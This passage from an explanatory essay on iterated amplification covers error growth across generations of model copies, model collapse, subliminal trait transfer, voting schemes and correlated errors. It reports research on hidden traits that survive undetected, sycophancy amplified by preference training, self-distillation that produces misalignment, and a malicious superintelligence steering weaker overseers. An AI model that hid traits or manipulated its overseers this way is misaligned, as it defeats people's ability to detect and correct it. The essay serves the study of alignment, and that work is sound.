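In another system, Magentic-One, 90 per cent of the failed runs contained evidence that contradicted the error, but the agents never used it. Better checking might have saved many of those runs. The study covered only failed runs, though, so it doesn't measure what share of errors the agents normally catch.

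## Errors when copies are trained on the work of copies

When one copy goes wrong in a long run, the developers can delete its work and start again. Starting again also weakens self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more mistakes after rereading its own. But it no longer removes a mistake once a model has been trained on it. Suppose Bob's copies design a thousand stations and put some of the ticket halls below the flood level, and the developers train the next model on all the plans. The mistake is now in the new model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so it can turn up in any project, including a new one. The new model's plans then become training data for its successor.

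### How much of an error each generation inherits

Let *e*<sub>*n*</sub> be the share of decisions on which generation *n* departs from Bob. Suppose the next generation keeps a multiple *a* of that error and adds *d* of its own:

*e*<sub>*n*+1</sub> = *a* × *e*<sub>*n*</sub> + *d*

Bob himself is generation 0 and has no copying error. If *d* is 1 per cent, the errors grow like this:

| Generation | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 1 | *a* = 1.5 |
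|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 1.75% | 3% | 4.75% |
| 5 | 1.94% | 5% | 13% |
| 9 | 2.00% | 9% | 75% |
| 10 | 2.00% | 10% | saturated |

With *a* at 0.5, the error settles at *d*/(1 − *a*), or 2 per cent. With *a* at 1, it rises by one percentage point per generation and reaches 10 per cent after ten generations. With *a* at 1.5, it reaches about 75 per cent after nine generations. The formula then passes 100 per cent, which only means that the model has few right decisions left that could become errors.

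Fresh data from Bob lowers *a*. If half of each generation's examples come from him and half from the previous generation, a model that learns the mixture faithfully inherits half of that generation's error. A reviewer who removes half of the bad examples has about the same effect. Without fresh data or review, the model inherits all of its predecessor's error, and *a* is 1.

For *a* to exceed 1, something has to favour the errors. Suppose the developers keep only the plans that look most convincing, and a plan that understates its flood risk is 1.5 times as likely to be kept as one that states it accurately. As long as such plans are rare, each generation trains on about 1.5 times as many of them as it would if the developers chose at random from its predecessor's plans.

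One process can have a different *a* for each kind of error. For example, reviewers might remove most arithmetic errors but prefer plans that flatter them. The copies would then get better at arithmetic and worse at giving unwelcome advice.

### Losing the rare cases

Researchers began to worry about repeated copying because AI-written text was filling the internet, where developers collect training data. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) argued that models trained on their predecessors' output gradually lose information about the original data, a process they called model collapse. Rare cases disappear first. Later, the output barely resembles the original data and often varies much less.

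The rare cases can disappear even if every model learns its training data perfectly. Suppose Bob stops all work and raises an alarm once in 10,000 decisions, and the developers train each generation on 10,000 decisions by the one before. The chance that 10,000 decisions at Bob's rate include no alarm is 0.9999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 37 per cent. If that happens, no later generation raises an alarm, because none of their training data contains one. After ten generations, the chance that the alarm has disappeared is about 84 per cent. In the other 16 per cent of cases, the copies raise it about six times as often as Bob, on average.

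An ordinary accuracy test would hardly detect either outcome. More common behaviour lasts longer. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) finds that the number of generations a model takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text.

Shumailov and colleagues identified two further sources of error. The model may be too simple to represent the original data, and the training method may have its own biases. These errors can make later generations of models leave things out and also produce things the original never would.

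They tested this by training a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text, then training each later generation on the output of the one before. Later generations produced more of the text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but also some that it would never have produced. Performance on real text got worse, but only slightly when they mixed in a random 10 per cent of the original data at every generation.

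Even without the original data, the decline may eventually stop. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that in the 2023 version of this work, the error on real text rose, then fell and levelled off at 12.5 to 50 per cent above the first model's. The recursion predicts this levelling off when *a* is below 1. It may have happened because the researchers started each generation from a model already trained on a large amount of human text.

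### Keeping the original data

In many of these experiments, the researchers threw away the old data at every generation. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping everything. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories, had each model write a new collection of the same size, and trained a fresh model either on the new stories alone or on all the stories so far. The error rose with each generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the old ones were kept.

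When Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced the old stories with an equally large set of entirely artificial ones, the models still got worse, though more slowly, so a larger training set was not the whole explanation.

They also proved a result for linear models, which predict a quantity by adding up weighted inputs. If new data replaces old, every generation adds the same amount to the average squared error. If the data accumulates, the new examples in generation *i* are only 1/*i* of the total. A random error in them moves the model only 1/*i* as far and adds 1/*i*² as much to the squared error. The total is then proportional to

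1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 generations, the part of the squared error that comes from noise in the data is 100 times its first value with replacement, but only 1.63 times with accumulation.

In this model, accumulation leaves *a* at 1, because nothing repairs an inherited error, but it makes *d* smaller with each generation. That keeps the total error bounded if the errors are random and partly cancel. If every generation errs in the same direction, as the digital twins did towards the average person, the total error grows in proportion to 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …. This sum has no limit, although it takes more than 80 generations to reach 4.

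Accumulation also worked less well for pictures of faces. The error still rose, though much more slowly than with replacement. The generated faces kept major features such as gender but seemed to lose glasses and accessories.

*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data can prevent collapse under standard statistical assumptions, even as the share of real data approaches zero. It also constructs artificial cases in which collapse happens arbitrarily quickly despite accumulation. For developers who collect new real data at every generation, *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) identifies how much weight they must give that data to prevent collapse.

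Part of the disagreement was over the meaning of "model collapse", for which Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One team called this collapse because the error had risen, and another said the models had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that developers can readily avoid the catastrophic forms of collapse, but that the loss of rare cases is a real threat. Their paper shares two authors with the work on accumulation, so it isn't an independent assessment of that work.

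*Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) tries to use a single generation to predict how likely a model is to lose most of its coverage of a rare category within a given number of rounds of training.

Bob's engineers would find the standard remedy hard to apply. They can keep his recorded decisions, which should preserve his alarms. But after ten generations the model stands in for tens of thousands of sittings of Bob and answers questions he never answered alone, so there is no original data to keep for those questions. The earlier generations' answers are available, but they came from smaller teams, and training on them would limit the model.

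### Documents that pass through many edits

Work can also pass through many rounds of copying without any retraining. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. A model might be asked to split a ledger into separate files by expense type, then merge the files back in date order. A perfect model would recover the original ledger. Each edit used a fresh session, so the model could see any earlier damage in the document but not the conversation in which it happened.

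The table gives the average similarity to the original document for five of the models. The last column shows what the result would have been if every round trip had lost the same share as the first.

| Model | After 1 round trip | After 5 | After 10 | After 10, at the first round's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 55% |
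| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 56% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 39% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 41% |

The damage accumulated more slowly than a constant rate of loss would imply, perhaps because the most fragile parts of a document were damaged first, leaving less to damage later. The researchers also had to reuse some edits, since most documents had fewer than ten. Results after one round trip did not reliably predict results after ten. GPT 5 was slightly ahead of Kimi K2.5 after one round trip but far behind it after ten.

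Laban and colleagues describe the errors as sparse but severe. Results varied greatly by subject, and 17 of the 19 models handled Python code without loss. Giving four of the models tools to read and write files and run code worsened their results by an average of 6 percentage points. These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.

This is evidence of drift in ability. The models damaged documents because they couldn't reproduce them reliably, and the experiment didn't test whether their aims or attitudes changed.

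Experiments based on the children's game of telephone are slightly more relevant to values. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), models repeatedly received a text, produced a new version and passed it on. The texts drifted towards attractors, the researchers' term for levels of a property, such as toxicity or length, that successive versions approach. The pull was stronger for toxicity than for length. Similarly, when *a* is below 1 in the recursion, the settling point depends on what each generation adds and not on the starting point, so a stable chain of copies can settle somewhere other than where Bob started.

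*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) repeatedly translated texts between languages and found that using more languages or models often increased the distortion. Making the models' word choices less random and giving them stricter instructions reduced it. Neither telephone experiment shows that the models' own values changed, because nobody retrained them.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

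Reviewers can only remove errors they can see. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment. The researchers told a teacher model to love cats and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and trained a student model on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes said cats. Code and written reasoning could carry traits too.

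The trait passed only when teacher and student shared the same original model or behaved very similarly. Cloud and colleagues partly explained this with a proof. If the two start from the same weights, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher on any data can't move the student away from the teacher's training goal. Training on the teacher's numbers can therefore make the student more like the teacher in other ways. Successive generations of Bob's copies would probably meet the condition of sharing an original model.

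*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces subliminal learning to a single direction in the teacher's activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. When the researchers removed that direction while the teacher was generating data, almost nothing passed to the student. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that traits can also pass between different models if the training questions cover a wide enough range of subjects.

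Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It disappeared when they retrained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, a method that takes less computing power because it trains only a small added component. The effect also depended on the opening instructions. One student named wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when the instructions matched those in its training, but in only 12.9 per cent when there were none. Before training, the figure was 8.9 per cent. Some of the most reliable results in the original study came from OpenAI's training service, which Nief and colleagues couldn't examine because OpenAI doesn't publish its methods.

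König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much of an unwanted behaviour passes from teacher to student in one round of copying. They altered the teachers' activations, trained students only on harmless data, and tested the students with requests designed to get models to misbehave. Llama-2 students acquired about 0.25 to 0.32 of the teacher's change once that change was strong enough, and Qwen2.5 students acquired up to 0.61. These ratios are rough estimates of *a* for a trait that no training example displays.

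If the ratio stayed at 0.61, less than 1 per cent of the trait would remain after ten generations. But Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, found that a trait can last much longer. They trained three models to prefer owls and passed the preference through ten generations using only numbers, starting each generation from a fresh copy of the same original model. The first models mentioned owls in every test answer, the next generation in 55.6 per cent and the tenth in 21.1 per cent. The average share that survived each step rose from 0.86 in the earlier generations to 0.93 in the later ones. At 0.93, what was left would halve in about ten more generations.

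A model could also keep the preference without expressing it. When Vo and colleagues removed the usual opening instructions, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its activations still differed from the original model's in the direction associated with the preference. Adding that difference to the original model's activations made that model mention owls, even without the instructions. A developer who tested the tenth generation only without the instructions would have wrongly concluded that the preference was gone.

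Vo and colleagues chose two of their three starting models because an unusually large share of those models' answers would pass the filter. They also tested only one trait, a harmless one, in one small model. Their results show that hidden traits can survive many generations, but don't show how often dangerous traits would.

### When repeated training strengthens a trait

None of these hidden traits grew. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether traits grow. They gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy and a superstitious faith in luck, then repeatedly trained new models on their predecessors' output. When each generation started from the original model and imitated its predecessor's answers, the traits mostly faded or stayed level. With enough data, one trait lasted at least 20 rounds without growing,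 which suggests an *a* close to 1.

Traits rarely grew under imitation, doing so in only 12 of 270 trials in which the models learned from free-standing documents. In one experiment with conversations, the faith in luck grew with 24 starting examples but faded with 26. The growth did not recur in any of ten repeats that used the same starting model but different random choices afterward. Models whose traits grew also tended to become incoherent, and one answered almost entirely in lucky emojis, so a developer would have noticed that something was wrong.

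Preference training, by contrast, reliably made traits grow across a wide range of settings, and the answers often stayed fairly coherent. At each round, Roe and colleagues trained the latest model to favour its own answers over the original model's. A simple example shows why traits grew. If each round pushes the model away from the original by half the distance it has already moved, that distance grows by half every time, so *a* is 1.5. When Roe and colleagues restarted from the original model at each round, the growth mostly disappeared.

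This favors imitation over continual selection. Sycophancy seems likely to grow under selection, because people may keep preferring answers that agree with them. But the models and training sets were small, and other work casts doubt on whether plain imitation is safe. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) repeatedly trained aligned models on their own safe output to improve their abilities. Some became misaligned as damage accumulated over the rounds, although the starting models had not appeared unsafe. The researchers have only an initial hypothesis about the cause, so it isn't clear which training methods would avoid the problem.

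*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) examined 54 runs in which models repeatedly revised their own prompts rather than their weights. Certain values remained stable throughout, and no model added a value that favoured deception, manipulation or the pursuit of power. This is evidence about the values models state, which could differ from how they act.

Developers can easily miss slow drift if they compare each generation only with the one before it. If *a* is 1 in the recursion, neighbouring generations differ by one percentage point, but the tenth differs from Bob by 10. *SAHOO* (2026) therefore measures each model's drift from the initial model.

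### Whether amplification supplies a better teacher

A supporter of Christiano's scheme can object that most of these experiments leave out the collaboration that is supposed to make it work. Instead of learning from a single predecessor no better than itself, as in plain self-training, each model in the scheme learns from Bob and several copies of its predecessor working together. The group should answer better than any one member. Bob also supplies fresh human judgement at each generation, although a model trained to imitate him does most of his work.

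The objection is valid but limited. In the 2018 experiments, the model learned to solve toy problems from a team that kept improving, but the program that stood in for Bob never misjudged what to ask.

But a team also inherits errors from its members. The inherited error is multiplied by the number of subquestions times the share of bad answers that Bob misses, as it is between the levels of a hierarchy. Amplification therefore brings *a* below 1 only if the team removes more inherited errors than it brings in.

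Copies of one model are also likely to share its faults. Suppose that, after several generations, every copy slightly undervalues step-free access. Bob asks three of them about cost, passenger numbers and safety, and each leaves the lifts out of its answer. The answers agree and the arithmetic is right, so he may not notice the fault. The team can teach engineering better than a single copy can, but it is no better at teaching what Bob cares about. Christiano hopes that corrigible copies would help Bob find such faults, which would lower *a*.

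The self-distillation result is a warning because some models became misaligned through training meant to improve their abilities. It may not apply to amplification, since no trusted person was dividing up the questions and judging the answers. A direct test would run Bob's loop for many generations and separately measure how well the copies answer and how far their priorities have moved from his. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of self-improving systems, still lists how to preserve goals and safeguards over many successive updates as an open question.

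## Correcting errors with votes and checks

Developers can give the same task to several copies and compare the results, instead of relying on a parent to notice a wrong answer. Christiano calls this reliability amplification, because the group fails less often than one copy would. The idea is older than AI safety. The designers of early computers also had to get dependable results from parts that sometimes failed.

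### Three tries and a majority

The mathematician John von Neumann (1956), in *Probabilistic Logics*, analysed the simplest remedy, which is to run three identical machines on the same input and accept the majority's output. If each machine goes wrong independently with probability *e*, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them are:

3*e*²(1 − *e*) + *e*³ = 3*e*² − 2*e*³

For small *e* this is about 3*e*², so an error rate of 1 per cent falls to 0.03 per cent.

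Now combine this with the team of ten calls in which one bad answer spoils the result. If three copies vote on every call, the team's error rate is about 10 × 3*e*², or 30*e*². That is lower than *e* as long as *e* is below 1/30, or about 3.3 per cent. (Without the approximations, the threshold is about 3.5 per cent.) Two generations starting on either side of the threshold go in opposite directions:

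| Starting error | After a vote | After ten calls | After a second vote | After ten more calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | 0.30% | 0.003% | 0.03% |
| 5% | 0.73% | 7.0% | 1.4% | 13% |

Without votes, the 1 per cent would have grown to 9.6 per cent and then to 63 per cent.

The table leaves out distillation, which adds a new copying error *d* in every generation. If one generation's error rate is *e*, the next generation's is 30*e*² + *d*. The rate can settle at a low level only if *d* is below 1/120, or about 0.8 per cent. If *d* is 0.1 per cent, the rate settles just above 0.1 per cent. Voting can therefore stop errors from accumulating, but it can't make a model more accurate than its latest round of training did.

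Von Neumann found a similar limit, because in his machines the part that counted the votes could fail too. If it failed at least one time in six, the output eventually became no better than a coin toss. He proved that one construction would work for a wide class of machines, but it needed parts that failed less than 0.73 per cent of the time, and it roughly tripled the number of parts for every extra step in the longest chain of operations. Ten steps would take about 59,000 times as many parts. He called this impractical and turned to a different design. Christiano's scheme avoids this growth because developers train one model to imitate the voting team, so the next generation starts again from single calls to that model.

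All of this arithmetic assumes that failures are independent. Von Neumann assumed this for simplicity, and said it would be "a good deal more realistic" to let failures depend on one another.

### A million moves without an error

Voting can work extremely well when the task suits it. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) built MAKER, a system to solve the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

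For each move, MAKER called a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, with the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position. The model returned the next move and the resulting position. MAKER repeated the call afresh until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, then passed that answer to the next step.

If each call is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong calls give the same answer, the right answer reaches a lead of *k* votes first with probability

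*p*<sup>*k*</sup> / (*p*<sup>*k*</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

The model's error rate was on the order of 1 in 1,000 for answers of ordinary length. At exactly that rate, the formula gives:

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 votes | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 votes | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

MAKER got every move right. It needed at least three calls per move, so more than three million calls. The cost of the calls grows in proportion to *s* ln *s* for a job of *s* steps, which is only slightly faster than the number of steps. By the same formula, a job a million times longer would need a lead of five votes for a 95 per cent chance of getting every move right. But the cost grows exponentially with the number of moves each call makes, because long sequences of moves rarely match exactly.

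The puzzle suited this method in almost every way. Each move had one right answer, so the system could count votes by exact match. The prompt supplied the strategy, and the position of the disks was all the information the next call needed. Meyerson and colleagues could also work out the right moves, which let them measure the error rate in advance and choose the lead accordingly. In a smaller experiment, the agents decided how to split up multiplication problems. With enough votes, they solved all the problems with five-digit numbers and about 95 per cent of those with six-digit numbers.

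Errors were not quite independent even in the puzzle. When the researchers tested 10,000 random steps twice, no step went wrong both times. But over the full million steps, the first two answers to a step were both wrong more often than expected by chance. Discarding very long or badly formatted answers removed some of these double errors, since excessive length and bad formatting were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

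One move took 18 votes. In the wrong answers the paper prints, the model had read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end. The correct answer won because the model gave it more often than any other. If the model had usually misread the list, extra votes would have made the wrong move more likely to win, and one wrong move would have spoiled the whole run.

### Voting when there are many good answers

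Bob's work rarely has a single right answer. If three good copies each design a station, they will produce three different plans, so no plan gets a majority. Christiano published a version of voting for this situation in 2016.

He defines a policy as a rule for what an agent does in every situation, and calls it benign only if it behaves well on every input. Because an agent's behavior is partly random, he treats the agent as a random draw from a distribution of policies. That distribution is *e*-close to benign if its total variation distance from some entirely benign distribution is at most *e*. In effect, each draw is a benign agent with probability 1 − *e* and an adversary with probability *e*. The developers must combine several draws into a group that has about the same ability but a much smaller *e*, and that answers within a fixed time, such as a day.

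Christiano proposed that three agents talk and then each suggest an action. Each agent votes for as many of the three suggestions as it approves of, and the group picks at random among those with the most votes. The outcome is fine if all three agents are well-meaning, and the scheme fails if at least two are adversaries, which has a probability of only about 3*e*².

The chance that exactly one agent is an adversary is about 3*e*. The result then depends on how well the other two can tell good suggestions from bad. Let *g* be the share of these cases in which the adversary's suggestion wins. The group fails with probability of about 3*ge*. If the group picks a suggestion at random, *g* is one third and the group is no better than one agent. If *g* is 0.1, the error falls to about 0.3*e*.

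That isn't enough to offset ten-call amplification, which would raise 0.3*e* to 3*e*. The developers could add a second round of voting, with three teams of three as the voters. If *g* stayed the same, the error would fall to 0.09*e*, and ten calls would bring it back up to 0.9*e*. Voting would then barely offset amplification, and it would take nine times as many agents, plus the time they spend arguing. Arguing also leaves each agent less time to think, so a more reliable group may be less capable.

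Long projects cause another difficulty. Suppose three copies begin work on a station. One plans a deep tunnel, another a viaduct and the third a new route around the town, and each suggests a sensible first step towards its own plan. Once the group chooses the first step towards the viaduct, it depends on the copy that knows what the viaduct is for. If that copy fails a week later, the others can't finish the job or judge whether its next step makes sense.

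Christiano answered that the agents must agree on a plan that any of them could continue. Having each pair share a plan would also be enough, if the third agent could settle the pair's later disputes. Agreeing on a plan is harder than agreeing on an action, because much of a good designer's plan may be difficult to put into words. MAKER avoided this problem because the puzzle's current position contained all the information that mattered.

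Christiano also worked out when ability grows faster than voting reduces it. Suppose one amplification raises ability by Δ′ and multiplies the error rate by *R*′, while one round of voting lowers ability by Δ and divides the error rate by *R*. Alternating the two can raise both ability and reliability if

Δ′ / log *R*′ > Δ / log *R*

With ten calls, *R*′ is 10. If *g* is 0.1, *R* is about 3.3, so undoing one amplification takes about 1.9 rounds of voting. Each round must therefore reduce ability by less than about 52 per cent of what one amplification adds.

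The condition is much easier to meet if voting squares the error. One majority vote then lowers an error of 0.01 per cent to 0.000003 per cent. Three amplifications of ten calls each raise it to only about 0.003 per cent, which is still below the starting rate. So at small enough error rates, the developers can follow each vote with several amplifications. Christiano called this the best case, in which well-meaning agents can always agree on a good answer. He expected a weaker reduction in practice, and thought it plausible but uncertain that his condition would hold. If voting didn't work well, he wrote, cascading failures could be fatal to the project of building a powerful trustworthy agent out of weak ones.

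He considered some form of reliability amplification essential for imitators. If an overseer misbehaves 1 per cent of the time, an agent that imitates it learns to misbehave 1 per cent of the time. In pure reinforcement learning, the overseer's misbehaviour changes the average reward for an action only slightly, so a well-trained agent should still avoid very bad actions.

### Recognising a good answer

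The voting scheme works only if well-meaning agents can recognise good suggestions better than chance. Christiano illustrated this with an agent that picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If its copies can't tell which answers are good, every answer looks equally unusual and no vote can bring the error rate below 1 per cent.

In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol (2026) tested a method that relies entirely on this ability. One model proposes an answer, and several checkers separately vote on whether it is acceptable. If too few approve, the first model writes new answers until one passes.

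In the first test, a user insisted on a wrong answer to a maths problem that GPT-4o mini had usually solved. The model then answered wrongly in 62 of 100 trials. In the second, an attacker tried to get a password out of a customer-service bot and succeeded in 11 of 50 trials. With six checkers, the failure rate fell from 62 to 15.6 per cent for the maths problem and from 22 to 3.2 per cent for the password. A checked answer to the maths problem cost about 6.6 times as much as an unchecked one.

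The checkers approved 21 per cent of bad answers to the maths problem and only 73 per cent of good ones. But checking didn't require good answers to match one another or outnumber the bad ones, which would help Bob's copies when there are many sound ways to build a station.

Watts and Sokol also estimated that enough checking to reduce the failure rate to one in a trillion would cost about 50 times as much as no checking, if all bad answers to the maths problem were equally easy to spot. When they allowed some bad answers to be more convincing than others, the estimate rose to 109 times. Both estimates extrapolate far beyond the 1,000 accepted answers in each experiment.

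They proved that more checking can make failure as rare as the developers like, provided that some safe answer has a higher approval rate than every unsafe one. If an unsafe answer has the highest approval rate, stricter checking makes it more likely to be the one that passes. A station plan that hides its flood risk could be such an answer. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can fully rule out this possibility when there are so many possible answers.

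### One member who outclasses the rest

Christiano also assumed that the agents have roughly equal abilities. If two people deliberate with a malicious superintelligence, they are likely to reach the decision it wants, even though they have two of the three votes. Even if they reject its own suggestion, it can argue for whichever of their two suggestions has a flaw they aren't capable enough to see.

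*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) models a similar imbalance, in which developers oversee a strong system through a series of overseers. It measures strength in Elo ratings, as in chess. In its numerical examples, oversight succeeded less than 52 per cent of the time against systems 400 points stronger than the initial overseer, and less often against stronger ones. A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent would expect to score about 9 per cent. The oversight figures depend on the settings chosen for the model, so they don't predict how well Bob would do.

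This assumption is more plausible inside Bob's army than in a mixed team, because copies of a single model should be well matched. It is less plausible when Bob or an older generation has to judge the work of a newer one.

### Inputs on which most copies fail

A reader of Christiano's proposal pointed out that voting does harm on questions where a copy is very likely to fail. If each of three copies has a 60 per cent chance of giving the same wrong answer, the majority is wrong 65 per cent of the time. More rounds of voting push this towards 100 per cent. An average error rate conceals the problem:

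| How the copies fail | Average error of one copy | Error after a majority vote of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time on every question | 1% | 0.03% |
| 60% of the time on one question in 60 | 1% | 1.08% |
| Always, on one question in 100 | 1% | 1% |

Christiano's definition avoids the objection by requiring a benign policy to behave well on every input. A copy that always fails on flooded stations isn't benign, however rare flooded stations are, so reliability amplification isn't meant to fix it. The reader then asked where the remaining failures would come from. An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction and helps its overseers find its faults. If its inputs are simple enough that it always stays corrigible, there should be no failures left for voting to correct.

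Two training runs on the same recordings can produce different imitators, and each imitator usually chooses its words partly at random. Some mistakes are therefore accidents of one run or one answer, and other copies won't repeat them. But another reader observed that combining three identical agents achieves nothing, and copies that share the same weights give nearly identical answers to any question where chance plays little part.

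Christiano proposed a separate process, security amplification, which aims to make it harder to find inputs that reliably cause failure. He imagined an agent that fails whenever it reads or even thinks of the words "not playing solitaire". Voting won't help in this case, because an attacker who knows the phrase can make every copy fail at once.

Under his proposed method, meta-execution, no copy reads the whole message. One copy knows only that it has a list of words. Other copies have each seen one word and answer questions about it, and together they work out what the sentence means. The copies also phrase their messages to one another partly at random. An attacker would then have to get the copies to compose the fatal phrase themselves, which should be harder than sending it.

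Christiano hoped that something similar might work for misleading arguments. Copies could check whether each conclusion follows from its premises without any copy having to read the whole persuasive argument. He was less confident about this defence, because an argument might pass every check and still be wrong. Critics thought it would make a hierarchy too limited for complicated work. One commenter added that such a hierarchy can probably carry out any computation, so a hostile input might subvert the whole hierarchy without corrupting any single member. Christiano later wrote that meta-execution can't work on its own, though he still considered the general approach plausible.

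Christiano noted that security amplification removes only the weaknesses that copies inherit from Bob, and leaves those that training introduces. If a copy fails on flooded stations because Bob's recordings contained none, training introduced the weakness. Neither of Christiano's two methods is designed to remove copying errors like this one.

### Errors that every copy shares

Suppose each copy independently gets 1 per cent of questions wrong, and all the copies also give the same wrong answer to 0.1 per cent of questions. A vote among three copies would cut the independent errors to 0.03 per cent, and a vote among a thousand would nearly eliminate them, but the shared error would stay at 0.1 per cent in both cases.

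Now the team asks ten different subquestions. If any of them can hit the shared blind spot, and the parent doesn't catch the wrong answer, the chance of a bad result is

1 − 0.999<sup>10</sup> ≈ 1.0%

The shared error has grown tenfold and is now more than three times the independent error, which is 0.3 per cent after the same vote and ten calls. If the next model learns these wrong answers, all of its copies will share them, so voting will not slow the error's growth. Another amplification raises the shared error to about 9.5 per cent, and a third amplification raises it to 63 per cent.

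Measurements of existing models suggest that shared mistakes are common. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined two large collections of multiple-choice answers. They took the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

| Collection | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
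|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often than others, but so did more accurate models, even when from different companies. Developers therefore can't assume that better copies will make more varied mistakes. These percentages cover only cases where both models were wrong, so they don't measure how often models fail together.

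Kim, Garg and colleagues also used models to grade other models' answers. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given. If the developers replace a vote among Bob's copies with a check by another copy, the checker may have the same blind spot.

Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate, as a test on Colombian law shows. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one model had the right answer. Giving weaker models an equal vote may explain part of the shortfall. But if 15 models were each right only 75 per cent of the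 time and their errors were independent, their majority would be right about 98 per cent of the time.

Models that learn the same false fact from shared training data will repeat it, but that can't be the only reason their errors are correlated. *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026) gave models random strings of characters and made them choose among several answers, none of which was right. Different models' choices still had correlations as high as 0.35. The paper attributes this to similarities in how the models are built and in what they tend to prefer. Imitators of Bob might lean the same way on questions his record doesn't cover, as the digital twins leaned towards the average person.

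Some of the apparent agreement between models comes from faulty tests. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models missed 160 of more than 12,000 problems. On seven problems, at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer, but the paper found cases where models had agreed because the test was flawed. The first version of *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026) reported that 67 models had all failed on 17 of 330 maths problems. An audit later traced all 17 to evaluation errors, 16 of them in the grading, so there was no problem that every model had missed.

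This correction weakens the claim that all models share certain blind spots in mathematics, but it doesn't explain away the wider pattern in the other studies. It also doesn't show that copies of one model would do as well as 67 models from 21 companies, since the copies are much less varied.

MAKER's researchers suggest improving a vote by rewording the question for each voter. This could help when a particular wording causes the mistake, but it would do less for a copy that has never learned that Bob keeps ticket halls above the flood level. Developers could also choose voters that differ from one another. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) warns that adding another accurate model can help little, or even make the result worse, if it repeats the mistakes of the models already in the group.

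Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, designed two rules that account for differences and correlations between models instead of counting every vote equally. One of the rules considers how surprising an answer's popularity is. *Consensus is Not Verification* found that signals of this kind did not reliably separate the truth from what models tend to agree on. No rule for combining votes can help when every voter gives the same wrong answer. The developers then need information from outside the group, such as a physical test of the tunnel or an answer from Bob himself.

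Many safety plans depend on the same kind of independence, because they combine several imperfect protections so that one will work when another fails. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai ask whether alignment techniques fail independently or have failures in common. If Bob's copies write the plans, vote on them and check the winner, a flood risk that the copies have never learned to see can pass through all three stages.

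## Guarantees against rare disasters, and how further training weakens them

Bob could correct a mistake that all his copies share, but he can't check everything, so a copy needs a way to decide when to ask him. The engineers want a method that guarantees that any event that would have been very unlikely with Bob in charge stays very unlikely with his copy in charge. Bob would never switch off the pumps in a tunnel full of workers, so the copy should almost certainly never do it either, even in a situation nobody thought to test.

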